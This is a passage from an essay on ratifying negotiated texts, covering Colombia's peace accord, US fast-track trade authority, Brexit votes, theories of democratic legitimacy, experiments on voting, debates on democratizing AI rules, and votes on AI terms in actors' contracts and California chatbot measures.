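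The state has been much slower to do its part. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, which the accord made responsible for monitoring, tracks 578 commitments (ThinkND's *Launch of the Kroc Institute’s Tenth Report on Colombian Peace Accord Implementation* (2026)). Only 36% are complete (MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026)). The government promised to give landless farmers three million hectares within 12 years, but the national comptroller expects this to take about 400 years at the present rate. Of the people who signed up to the accord, 521 have been murdered.

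Other armed groups, including FARC dissidents, moved into territory the FARC had left. Colombia's military estimates that these groups now have about 29,000 members, up from 13,000 in 2022. Some people doubted in 2016 that peace with only one armed group would make them safer, and they had reason to.

Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, calls the accord a mess and says the "false peace" has badly harmed the country. He has cut the budget of the special court that tries former guerrillas and soldiers and broken off talks with other armed groups. At his government's request, the UN mission will stop monitoring rural reform. Santos blames the country's problems on the failure to carry out the accord, not on its terms.

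A Yes vote might have made the accord harder to attack. CIPS's *The Promise of Peace and Justice in Colombia* cites a magistrate of the special court who said the 2016 rejection had made people sceptical of the new courts from the start. This is plausible, since lenient punishment was one of the No campaign's main themes. But the rejection is a poor explanation for the delay in land reform, which was popular even in the year of the vote.

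## Ratification by a legislature

Colombia's Congress approved the revised peace accord within a week of its signing, while a second plebiscite would have taken months. Unlike ordinary voters, legislators can also have staff read a 300-page text, call witnesses to explain it, and ask for something in return for their votes. If they reject the text, they can vote again within days.

On 12 June 2015, the US House of Representatives voted separately on two parts of a trade bill, both of which had to pass, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019). Members voted 219 to 211 for new trade procedures for the president but 302 to 126 against aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Many Democrats who supported the aid voted against it to block the rest of the bill. Six days later, the House voted on the trade procedures again without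 the aid and approved them by 218 to 206.

Legislators also answer to parties. A voter who dislikes the prime minister can support the prime minister's treaty without penalty, but a member of parliament who breaks with the party may lose its backing at the next election. Party loyalty helps negotiators by making some votes easy to predict, but it can also mean that better terms win few extra votes.

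### Up-or-down votes and the power to amend

In an up-or-down vote, legislators accept or reject a whole text and cannot change it. With most ordinary bills, they can remove a bad clause and pass the rest. An amendment to a negotiated agreement is a counter-offer, because the other side has to accept it too.

Legislators can also approve a text with conditions. In 1978 the US Senate approved the first of two Panama Canal treaties only after adding a condition that the United States could use force to reopen the canal if it closed. Panama nearly rejected the treaty because of this condition, and the Senate had to add reassuring language to the second treaty to save the deal.

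Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2018) argue in *Fast-Track Authority* that the power to amend can hurt even the legislature that holds it. Suppose a trade agreement would create 100 points of gains, and the American and foreign negotiators agree to split them equally. Before Congress votes, the foreign country's firms spend 20 points, which they cannot recover, upgrading their products for American customers. If Congress can amend the agreement, it can change the split to 99 points for the United States and 1 for the foreign country. The foreign government will accept, because 1 point is better than nothing and the 20 points are gone either way. The foreign country ends up 19 points worse off than if it had never negotiated. A government that expects this will refuse to negotiate, and the United States will lose the 50 points it could have had.

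A legislature's power to amend can also disrupt the last stage of a negotiation, even when nobody has invested anything. Negotiators often hold back a final concession until it will close the deal. If the other side's legislature can reopen the text, the concession won't close the deal, and it makes more sense to save it for the legislature's demands. The talks may then fail even though there were terms both sides could have accepted.

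### Fast-track trade authority

Fast track, officially called Trade Promotion Authority, is a procedure in which the US Congress agrees to vote on trade agreements without amending them. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act of 2015* (2015) traces it to the Kennedy Round, after which Congress declined to implement either the agreement on the American Selling Price or a code on anti-dumping duties. In the early 1970s, the House passed a bill to let the president put such agreements into effect unless Congress objected, but the bill failed in the Senate. Under the compromise in the Trade Act of 1974, Congress votes on each agreement by a deadline.

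Committees get 45 session days to consider the bill that implements an agreement. Each chamber can then debate it for at most 20 hours before voting by simple majority, so a minority of senators cannot block it by prolonging the debate. The ban on amendments also prevents a deadlock between the chambers, because nothing could force the House and Senate to agree on one version if they amended the bill differently.

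Members of Congress may want the ban for reasons of their own. *When Is It Optimal to Delegate* (Celik, Karabay and McLaren, 2015) suggests that the ban stops them from competing to win protection for industries in their own districts, a contest that can leave them all worse off. *Fast track authority and international trade negotiations* treats a vote on fast track as a choice of whether the president or the majority in Congress represents the country. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi find strong support for this view in every congressional vote on fast track since 1974.

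In exchange for giving up amendments, Congress gets more influence over the negotiations. It sets objectives for the negotiators, and the president must consult its committees and give 90 days' notice before signing. The US International Trade Commission must report on the likely economic effects within 105 days after signing. Committees also hold "mock markups", in which they propose changes to a draft of the implementing bill. The president doesn't have to accept the changes but often does. If the president fails to consult, Congress can withdraw the fast procedure.

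Either chamber can withdraw the promise not to amend by changing its own rules. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* notes that the chambers usually modify the procedure but keep the ban on amendments. Congress has also had parts of agreements renegotiated before voting on them, including the one that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020. Foreign governments may therefore face new demands after they think negotiations are over, though these come from a president who wants the deal to pass.

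Congress has approved every agreement that presidents have submitted under fast track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022). This record overstates how readily Congress approves agreements, because presidents need not submit those that seem likely to lose. President Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with eleven other countries in 2016 but never sent it to Congress.

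Fast track expired in July 2021. The Congressional Research Service reports that scholars have noticed presidents making more "mini-deals", which Congress does not specifically approve. In *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, LeClercq (2026), a former US trade official, argues that Congress gave up its main say in trade negotiations when it let fast track lapse. LeClercq wants Congress to have more control, including over a future Democratic president. If a legislature offers negotiators no workable way to win its approval, they may look for agreements that don't need it.

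### Three defeats for the Brexit agreement

In June 2016, 52% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. This was in effect a mandate referendum, since the ballot did not set the terms. In November 2018, Theresa May's government and the EU settled on a 585-page withdrawal agreement and a short, non-binding declaration about their future relationship. By law, the House of Commons had to approve the agreement before the government could ratify it.

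The most disputed part was the backstop, a guarantee that there would be no customs posts on the Irish border. Unless the two sides found another solution, the whole United Kingdom would stay in a customs union with the EU, and Northern Ireland would follow additional EU rules. Many Conservatives feared that Britain could never leave this arrangement. The DUP, whose ten MPs May needed for a majority, objected to different rules for Northern Ireland. Labour, the main opposition party, wanted closer ties with the EU and a general election.

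MPs rejected the agreement three times in 2019.

| Date | Yes | No | Margin of defeat | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 202 | 432 | 230 | |
| 12 March | 242 | 391 | 149 | The EU had given legal assurances that the backstop was meant to be temporary |
| 29 March | 286 | 344 | 58 | MPs voted on the withdrawal agreement without the declaration, and May had promised to resign if it passed |

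Two weeks after the first defeat, MPs voted by 317 to 301 for a deal that replaced the backstop with unspecified "alternative arrangements". They could tell May what they wanted but could not amend the treaty itself, and the EU refused to reopen it, so she obtained the assurances instead. On the day of the second vote, her attorney general advised that Britain still had no legal way to leave the backstop on its own if talks broke down over genuine differences. The Speaker then ruled that the government could not put the same proposal to another vote, which is partly why May left the declaration out of the third vote.

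May gained 84 votes between January and the end of March, although the text of the withdrawal agreement did not change. The chance to vote again helped her, but it also made it less risky for MPs to vote No the first time.

MPs also rejected the alternatives. On 13 March they voted against leaving without a deal, although that was the legal default if they approved no deal and the EU granted no more time. They then held non-binding votes on eight options on 27 March and four on 1 April, and none passed. A proposal for a customs union came closest, losing 276 to 273, and one for another referendum lost 292 to 280.

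Suppose 40 of 100 MPs like the deal best, 30 would rather leave the EU without one, and 30 would rather stay. Both groups of 30 rank the deal second. The deal would beat either alternative 70 to 30 in a direct contest. But if each group of 30 thinks a No vote will lead to its first choice, both will vote No and the deal will lose 60 to 40. May warned MPs that rejecting her deal could mean leaving without one or not leaving at all, and each warning frightened one group but encouraged the other.

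MPs voted Yes or No on each option separately, and cabinet ministers abstained, so no one could tell from the results which option would have beaten the others head to head. The Commons may therefore have had a majority for some compromise even though it rejected every option.

### How a revised deal passed

Boris Johnson replaced May in July 2019, and in October the EU agreed to reopen the text after all. The new deal kept most of the agreement but removed the backstop. Northern Ireland alone would follow many EU rules on goods, with checks on trade from the rest of the United Kingdom, and its Assembly would vote periodically on whether to continue. The DUP liked this even less than the backstop, but the Conservatives who had opposed May's deal now supported Johnson's.

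On 22 October, MPs voted 329 to 299 to advance the bill implementing the agreement. Minutes later, they voted 322 to 308 against Johnson's plan to push it through the Commons in three days. Some of the bill's supporters hoped to amend it, so the deal might not have survived unchanged. Johnson paused the bill and sought an election, which his party won in December with a majority of 80. The Commons passed the bill by 330 to 231 in January 2020, and Britain left the EU at the end of the month.

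The October vote suggests the new terms and new leader had made a difference before the election. The election then gave Johnson enough loyal MPs to pass the bill without unwelcome amendments. The election result did not show that most voters supported the deal, because the Conservatives won 56% of the seats with 44% of the vote.

### Did parliaments shape the Amsterdam Treaty?

The British Parliament forced changes by rejecting a finished text, but a parliament can also influence a text while negotiators are still writing it. In *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, König and Slapin (2004) looked for this influence in the EU's Amsterdam Treaty. They examined whether a government gained more from having a parliament that opposed further integration or from making the first proposal.

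In their bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and the more patient side gets more. They assumed that a government was more patient if its parliament opposed integration in more policy areas. Finland's parliament did so in five areas out of six, which gave Finland a patience score of 5/6. The European Parliament, which had no national parliament to satisfy, scored zero. If the European Parliament makes the first offer, the model gives it a share of

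(1 − 5/6) / (1 − 0 × 5/6) = 1/6,

and gives Finland the other 5/6. König and Slapin conclude that constraints at home may matter more than moving first.

This conclusion is partly built into their method, since they assumed that constraints make governments patient and used a model in which patience is an advantage. A better test is how close the model's predictions came to the actual treaty. On policy issues such as workers' rights and the environment, the prediction from the game between Finland and the European Parliament missed by 0.70 on their scale, while the best prediction based only on who made the proposal missed by 1.24. On institutional issues, such as the organisation of the European Commission, the best prediction that included parliamentary constraints missed by 1.09, slightly more than the 1.01 for a model without them. The study therefore offers some evidence that national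 parliaments influenced policy, but little that they influenced the design of EU institutions.

Denmark ended up closest to what it wanted on both kinds of issue, but its parliament may not be the only reason. The Amsterdam Treaty needed the approval of five-sixths of the Danish parliament or, failing that, a majority in a referendum. Danish voters had rejected the previous EU treaty in 1992, so the other governments had good reason to worry about the voters as well as parliament. Hug and König report that the Amsterdam Treaty fell short of five-sixths in parliament in 1998, and 55% of voters then approved it. Thirteen of the fifteen member states ratified the treaty without a referendum.

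### Choosing a ratifier for a long technical text

A legislature is best suited to ratifying a long technical text if its members can influence the negotiations early, accept that they cannot rewrite the text afterwards, and have time to question experts before they vote. It is less suitable if party leaders decide how members vote, or if the people most affected have few representatives. A legislature may also reject a text that most members prefer to any single alternative, because they disagree about what a No vote would lead to.

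A public vote is a better choice when the main decision is simple enough to explain in a campaign, even if the text is not. The case for one is stronger if legislators have a personal stake in the outcome, or if parties have failed to represent a large part of the public. In the earlier power-grid example, voters could reasonably judge whether fewer hours of blackout were worth higher costs, but a legislative committee would be better placed to ask engineers whether the mathematical model behind the figures was sound.

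Denmark's rule combines legislative and popular ratification by sending a text to the voters if it lacks overwhelming support in parliament. Just over a sixth of the legislators can therefore force a referendum, so negotiators still have to consider what the public will accept.

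## What a ratifying vote adds to a bargain's authority

A peace settlement binds people who would never have signed it, and a union contract covers members who took no part in the talks. Supporters of ratification believe that a vote gives such a text an authority that the bargainers' signatures cannot. They might mean rightful authority, which a text has if the people it covers really have a moral duty to comply with it, or perceived legitimacy, which it has if they believe they do. A secretly rigged vote may produce perceived legitimacy without rightful authority, while an honest vote that nobody trusts may give a text rightful authority that people don't recognize. Barnett (2003), in *Constitutional Legitimacy*, remarks that perhaps most writing on legitimacy is about the perception, whereas he wants to know when the perception would be warranted. Experiments can show whether voting changes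 what people believe, but they can't settle Barnett's question.

### The case for a vote

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that any law the people have not ratified in person is void. He thought a wise outsider could draft the laws but should have no power to enact them. Only a free vote could show whether a draft matched the general will, roughly what citizens want for the community as a whole. Ratifying a bargain looks a lot like this, except that Rousseau's citizens were supposed to consider the common good, while a union member voting on a contract mostly considers wages and shifts.

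Theories of constituent power, the people's power to make and unmake their constitution, apply a similar idea to a country's most basic law. A legislature gets its powers from the constitution, so on this view it can't replace the constitution by itself. Lenowitz (2022), in *Constitutional ratification without reason*, traces the invention of constitutional ratification partly to the Berkshire Constitutionalists, a movement in western Massachusetts during the American Revolution. They held that representatives could draft a constitution but not impose one. Massachusetts voters rejected a draft in 1778 and approved another in 1780.

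The theory of constituent power doesn't always lead to a popular vote. Emmanuel Sieyès, who made the idea famous during the French Revolution, thought that specially chosen representatives could exercise this power for the nation. 3:16 AM's *Lucia Rubinelli, Constituent Power* criticizes the "bewildering variety" of ways theorists have used such terms since Rousseau. Verdugo, in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, argues that the theory fails even to explain how people actually make constitutions.

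Other arguments for a vote don't depend on treating the people as the text's author. One is that a vote gives people an equal say. A village with no weapons gets no seat at peace talks, but its people's votes count as much as anyone's. Ratification also lets people outside the talks reject a deal in which the negotiators have served their own interests, for example by including well-paid posts for themselves or an amnesty for their own crimes. That check is weak when a No would leave voters much worse off, which the budget official in Romer and Rosenthal's model uses to his advantage.

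A vote also makes acceptance public. After the count, everyone knows how many people accepted the terms, and knows that everyone else knows it too. A politician who later says that the people never wanted the settlement has to explain the result. But a narrow result or a low turnout makes the settlement's weakness just as public, whereas negotiators who skip the vote can still claim that a silent majority supports them.

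### What a yes-or-no vote can authorise

Lenowitz examines the three justifications for ratifying constitutions that he finds most promising: that ratification lets the people exercise constituent power, improves representation, and helps make a constitution legitimate. He concludes that none of them holds in every context. He therefore objects to experts recommending ratification as a matter of course, but does not claim that nobody should ever use it.

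In his argument about constituent power, Lenowitz holds that voters can author a constitution only if each is capable of a "meaningful choice", which means understanding the proposal, judging it by her own values and interests, and voting accordingly. Constitutions are long and technical, and a country adopts one so rarely that voters get little practice. He therefore expects most of them to lack the necessary information through no fault of their own.

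Agency law, which Lenowitz also examines, has a comparable standard. Suppose a shop assistant buys a van for the shop without permission. The owner can later ratify the purchase and become bound by it, but generally not if the assistant hid an important fact, such as a large debt attached to the van. If public votes had to meet that standard, a Yes to a long accord that few people had read would authorise very little.

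A Yes vote also doesn't show that voters preferred the text to the drafts the bargainers discarded. This is a serious objection to saying that the people authored the bargain, but it seems less serious if voters only have to give permission. A patient can consent to an operation without having designed it, and a tenant can accept a standard lease. But both need to know roughly what they are agreeing to, so Lenowitz's point about ignorance still applies.

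Unlike the 2016 Brexit vote, a vote on a finished text at least gives people terms to accept. Hobolt, Tilley and Leeper (2020), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Legitimacy After Referendums*, note that the 2016 vote gave no firm guidance on which kind of Brexit would be legitimate to voters.

*Condorcet Jury Theorem and Popular Consent* (2021), a review of an earlier article by Lenowitz, replies more boldly that an electorate can choose well even though individual voters are often ignorant. The Condorcet jury theorem is, roughly, that if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. The review compares 55 convention delegates, each right 95% of the time, with 1,000,001 voters, each right only 50.5% of the time. Both groups are almost certain to reach the right decision,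 but the chance of a wrong majority is about 49 times smaller for the voters.

Nearly all of that accuracy comes from assuming that voters judge independently. If the million voters instead follow five broadcasters with equal audiences, each right 50.5% of the time, the majority is right only about 51% of the time. Even if voters are independent, the majority is almost certain to be wrong when each voter is right 49.5% of the time. Independence is hard to assume in a bitter campaign, given the evidence that many Colombians took their cues from Santos or Uribe.

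It is also unclear what "right" would mean in a vote on a bargain. In the review, the right outcome is the one voters would have chosen if fully informed. But if a contract benefits long-serving union members at the others' expense, as in the earlier example, fully informed members would still disagree. Even the right outcome would still need the voters' permission, just as a doctor who could perfectly predict which treatment a patient would choose would still have to ask.

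### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Barnett thinks it is a mistake to speak of popular consent. He argues that consent binds only the people who give it, so a majority can't consent for a minority.

Barnett rejects the common argument that voters agree to accept the result, as players of a game agree to the rules, because people may vote in self-defence. A person who votes for a candidate promising lower taxes may only be trying to limit the damage that lawmakers can do, without accepting their right to tax. People who abstain have agreed to even less. Barnett insists that consent means nothing unless a person can refuse, and there is no way to refuse if voting for the winner, voting for the loser and staying at home all count as consent.

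He also rejects the idea that people consent by continuing to live in a country. A government can tell people to obey or leave only if it already has authority over them, so their decision to stay can't be the source of that authority. The founding generation's approval of the US Constitution doesn't establish consent either. It was approved by majorities of delegates, who were elected by majorities of those allowed to vote, and most inhabitants had no vote.

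All this applies to ratification. A union member who votes No and loses has plainly said no, and the contract takes effect anyway.

Rousseau thought only the original agreement to form a community had to be unanimous, and that citizens who were later outvoted had been mistaken about the general will. That is hard to believe of people who may have fully understood a peace settlement and voted against it because it would free the men who had killed their relatives.

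A better reply does not depend on the minority having consented. Suppose 55 people out of 100 want a settlement and 45 don't. If the settlement needed unanimous support, all 100 would stay under the old arrangements, which 55 of them reject and which may never have been put to a vote either. Requiring unanimity would still let one group impose on another, but it would be the smaller group imposing on the larger. When people need a single rule and cannot agree on it, a majority vote at least gives each of them the same weight.

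I think this reply succeeds only where people already accept that they form one group.

Part of the dispute in Northern Ireland was whether the people of Northern Ireland or those of the whole island were entitled to decide. No vote could settle that, because choosing who could vote already assumed an answer. Requiring a separate majority on each side can help, but someone still has to decide which groups need their own majority.

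Barnett argues that without unanimous consent, a constitution is legitimate only if its procedures give enough assurance that the laws it produces are not unjust. On this view a ratifying vote might be a useful safeguard, but it could not make a settlement legitimate if the outvoted minority were left unprotected. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* quotes a different condition from the constitutional theorist Joel Colón-Ríos, who ties a constitution's democratic legitimacy to whether the people can remake it. An outvoted minority seems to have more reason to comply with a settlement if it can try again later to change it.

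### A Yes given under threat

Some people vote Yes despite disliking the text because they fear what would follow a No. A bad alternative doesn't always invalidate consent. A patient who will die without surgery can validly agree to it. But handing over a wallet at gunpoint doesn't give the robber a right to the money, because the robber, unlike the surgeon, created the danger in order to get it.

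A vote to ratify a peace settlement may authorise the government to make a concession without giving the other side a moral claim to it. Suppose voters approve an amnesty because an armed group will otherwise resume its attacks. Their Yes can reasonably authorise the government to grant the amnesty, since officials needed permission to make a painful concession on the public's behalf. It is much less clear that the armed group has a moral claim to the amnesty, because voters agreed to it to prevent attacks the group had no right to make. There may still be good reasons to keep the promise, including the danger that nobody will believe the next one if the government breaks it.

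In the 100-point example, voters who fear the end of a ceasefire approve a text that leaves them worse off. The vote count would be the same whether the ceasefire was bound to lapse or the bargainers wrote in the lapse to frighten people. If they wrote it in, the Yes vote gives them little authority over the points they gained by doing so.

Levine and colleagues also require a contract to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion, which the Nash formula doesn't measure. So someone has to examine how the fallback came about before treating a high Nash product or a large Yes vote as a sign of free agreement.

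### Do votes make decisions seem more legitimate?

The best field evidence comes from 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing infrastructure projects to propose for funding. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 17 of them to choose by popular vote and 32 to choose at meetings, as villages normally did. Each village picked one general project and one that only women could choose. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, while the votes drew 807 people on average, 79% of those eligible.

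Olken then surveyed about five people per village. He found large differences in favour of voting.

| What villagers told the survey | Increase with a vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The project matched their wishes | 21 |
| They would benefit from it | 18 |
| They would contribute labour, money or food | 17 |
| They were satisfied with the programme | 13 |
| They would use the project | 10 |

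Voting had no effect on the type of general project that villages chose, such as a road or an irrigation system. The differences also largely remained when Olken controlled for each project's type and location and for whether it was the respondent's favourite. Satisfaction with the women's project rose only among women, who were the only ones allowed to vote on it. This is good evidence that taking part mattered in itself.

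The effect varied widely around the average. In one of the poorer villages, a vote raised the perceived fairness of the project by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in one of the richer villages it made essentially no difference. The study ended before construction, so it is unknown whether villagers kept their promises to contribute. They were also choosing among several local projects, which is less contentious than accepting or rejecting a deal between old enemies.

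In a Swedish experiment, Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012, *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*) gave 12 high-school classes, with 215 students in total, money to donate to charity or spend on an activity. In some classes the students decided by secret ballot, and in others the teacher decided. The experiment also varied whether students could discuss the question first. Both voting and discussion significantly raised the perceived legitimacy of the procedure, but discussion added no significant further gain where students also voted. Students seemed to value having influence and showed no sign of thinking that voting produced better decisions.

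Only three classes experienced each combination, so one popular teacher or noisy classroom could have affected the results considerably. The results do fit the same group's earlier findings, including a 2012 experiment by Esaiasson and co-authors. Persson and colleagues summarise those findings as showing that, when everyone had ample opportunity for discussion, direct democracy produced significantly higher perceived legitimacy than decisions by representatives or experts.

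The group later became much less optimistic about procedures. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) concluded from 28 experiments that the strongest influence by far on whether people accepted a decision was whether they got the outcome they wanted. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* likewise finds that people consider a decision much more acceptable when it goes their way.

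This need not contradict Olken. Suppose a vote raises acceptance from 80% to 90% among winners and from 30% to 40% among losers. Acceptance has risen in both groups, but the gap between them is still 50 points. For a contested settlement, the losers' reaction probably matters most, because they might resist it.

Turnout and the margin of victory affect whether people think a government should follow a referendum result. *Conditional Legitimacy* (2019) reports an experiment in Norway on hypothetical referendums about EU membership, which varied the turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side. The share of people who thought the government should follow the result ranged from virtually everyone to only a quarter, according to Arnesen, one of the researchers, in *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result* (2019). People on the losing side wanted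 a larger majority before they would treat the result as a mandate.

In later experiments with 17,956 people in six European countries, reported in Arnesen's *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, people needed more persuading to accept a change they opposed than to accept an unwanted status quo. A Yes vote normally brings change, so the people it disappoints may be harder to reconcile to the result than those disappointed by a No. *Beyond the Ballot*, by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), found a similar bias towards the status quo across seven countries, and worries that the majority among voters might not reflect the majority of the public.

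All these respondents were judging hypothetical votes, and EU membership was an unusual subject at the time. *The Status Quo Bias in Referendums*, from the same project, reports surveys conducted between May 2017 and January 2018, when Britain was negotiating its exit after a narrow vote to leave. Evidence from real ratifications is thinner. In *The Citizen as Founder*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount review the evidence on constitutions and find "some limited support" for the hope that ratification improves legitimacy, reduces conflict and helps constitutions last. Countries choose whether to hold such votes, so those that do may have been more united to begin with.

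### Do AI's rules need democratic authorisation?

Researchers disagree about whether AI's rules should come from experts or from the people they affect. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) covers both positions, citing for example Riesen and Boespflug's proposal to anchor AI in moral expertise. On the democratic side, the team behind Delphi, an AI system trained on many people's moral judgments, objected that a top-down approach would make scientists impose their own values, which is "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". Gabriel and Keeling similarly warn of "unjust value imposition or even domination".

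The democratic argument begins with moral disagreement. If everyone knew which rules were correct, their correctness would justify imposing them. But reasonable people disagree about which rules are correct, and even about whether any are, so democrats want a fair political process to justify the rules instead.

Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of its rules. The refusal limits what the user can do without ordering them to do anything, and the people who wrote the rules are responsible for that limit. Whether they have coerced the user depends on the user's alternatives. If the user can easily switch assistants or walk to a shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food, but it may well be coercive if that assistant has become the standard way to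 shop.

Advocates of deciding AI rules democratically have to show that these rules can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified without some further reason, that a democratic process can provide that reason, and that experts can't deal with the problem themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims. The last is doubtful, for instance, because experts could try to keep several differently aligned systems available, so that nobody has to depend on one.

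Experts could also use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule gives each moral theory a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted score. Suppose one theory scores a strict blackout cap at 10 and a loose one at 4, while another scores them at 0 and 8. If the first theory has 60% of the weight, the strict cap wins 6 to 5.6. If the weights are equal, the loose cap wins 6 to 5. The rule may be sensible, but someone has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about the theories will probably disagree about the weights too.

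Defenders of democracy have a similar problem, because any democratic procedure already contains moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal. Steingrüber and Baum ask what justifies those assumptions to someone who rejects them. They also worry that people with very different values will agree only on rules too weak to regulate AI effectively. A majority can approve stronger rules because it doesn't need everyone's agreement, but it then coerces the people it outvotes, which is Barnett's objection.

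The jury theorem doesn't settle the dispute either. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a panel of experts could appeal to it as well. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that led democrats to want a vote.

The emphasis on users' alternatives works better for assistants than for the systems most suited to formal specifications. A household can't easily switch to a different power grid. Having several DNA-screening systems with different rules could make things worse, because someone trying to build a pathogen would look for the most lenient one. The potential victims aren't users, so they gain nothing from users' freedom to switch. The case for giving the wider public a say therefore seems stronger for these systems than for a shopping assistant.

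Steingrüber and Baum suggest that, for at least some uses, the best approach may combine expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against monopoly. A ratifying vote could be one such combination, with specialists preparing a specification and the public deciding whether it takes effect. But someone would first have to decide who counts as the public, and no existing electorate is an obvious choice for an AI system used in many countries.

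## Bargained AI rules that have faced a vote

American film and television actors have voted twice on rules for AI, each time as part of a contract that also set their pay. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiates with an alliance of studios and streaming companies, and the members then accept or reject the whole contract.

### The actors' contracts

The first vote, in December 2023, followed a strike of nearly four months. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland, the union's president and chief negotiator at the time, announced that members had approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%. Under the contract, a studio generally needed an actor's consent before creating a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of the actor's voice or likeness) and had to pay for using it. Some well-known members opposed the contract because they thought these protections were too weak.

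The second vote, which ended in June 2026, did not follow a strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports a 91.42% Yes vote on a turnout of 19.25%. Yes votes rose by 13 percentage points as a share of ballots, but fell from about 30% to 18% of eligible members. No votes also fell, from 8% of eligible members to less than 2%. Perhaps most members were content, or assumed that the contract would pass without them.

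The main new AI rule in 2026 covers synthetic performers, which are AI-generated actors that do not copy any particular real person. The studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". If a production plans to use a synthetic performer, the union can negotiate over it. The producers must show that it would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one.

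Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the comparison with a replica narrows the use of synthetic performers considerably. The two can do almost the same things, but a replica is based on a real actor, who must consent and be paid. On this reading, a studio could rarely name anything that only a synthetic performer would add. But the two sides did not define "significant additional value", and a studio might argue that saving an actor's fee is valuable in itself.

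If the two sides cannot agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned. If damages were capped at the actor's pay, say $20,000 for a role, a studio that used a synthetic performer and lost the case would pay about what the actor would have cost, so it would risk little by trying. With no fixed limit, the studio risks more, although nobody can know how much more until arbitrators have decided some cases.

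The members therefore approved a way of settling disputes more than a rule about when studios may use synthetic performers. Voters in Northern Ireland similarly approved an agreement in 1998 that left police reform to a commission. The members' contract lasts until 30 June 2030, according to Screen Daily, so arbitrators may have to apply the phrase to technology that no member had seen when voting.

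### A Yes to pay, pensions and AI together

The 2026 contract also merges two pension plans and adds 1% to the studios' contribution rate. When a film or show reaches a fifth of a streaming service's subscribers within 90 days, the studio will pay a union fund 35% of the residuals it owes the actors, up from 25%. The union had wanted a lower audience threshold for the payment, and people close to the talks told TheWrap that the higher rate was a compromise.

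Suppose the pay and pension terms are worth $1,000 a year more to a member than what she expects after a No. She will vote Yes whether she thinks the AI terms will gain her another $300 or cost her $300. The 91% result is therefore compatible with most members liking the AI terms and with most disliking them. It shows only that few voters disliked them enough to give up the other terms. A member who wanted much stronger AI rules could sensibly vote Yes if a No seemed likely to leave the weaker 2023 rules in place.

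A separate ballot on the AI terms would have shown members' views of them more clearly, but it could have undone trades between those terms and pay. The union could instead have sent members a non-binding survey along with the ballot. Even a clear result would have shown only what actors wanted. Film audiences and performers outside the union had no vote, although the rules on synthetic performers affect them too.

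Union members sometimes reject proposed deals, even though other deals have passed by large margins. On 23 August 2026, workers at John Deere, which makes farm machinery, rejected the company's proposal to extend their contract through 2029. Their union attributed the result to the offer's failure to deal with job security while 1,600 workers were without their jobs (UAW, 2026). It did not list AI among the complaints. The workers also had a comfortable fallback, because their existing contract continued until new talks in 2027.

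The union's leaders did not defend that offer, so members were not overruling their own negotiators when they voted on it. Deere workers did overrule theirs in 2021, when they voted down two agreements that UAW negotiators had accepted, the first by 90% and the second by 55%. They then approved a third with 61%.

### Rival ballot measures on children's chatbots

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure that would have barred minors from certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media, according to Ballotpedia (2025). In December, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed a competing measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters. Both measures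 provided that only the one with more Yes votes would take effect.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a single ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Both had good reasons to avoid a contest. Ride-hailing and delivery companies had spent $200 million on one California measure in 2020, and Common Sense could not have matched that. OpenAI would have had to campaign against a children's group while families were suing it over suicides. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the "societal license to be able to operate" (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). In the joint announcement, Common Sense founder Jim Steyer said competing measures would confuse voters (Common Sense Media, 2026).

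The merger also kept those voters from choosing between a stricter measure and a looser one. They could only accept the compromise or keep existing law, which put the two former rivals in much the same position as the budget official in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

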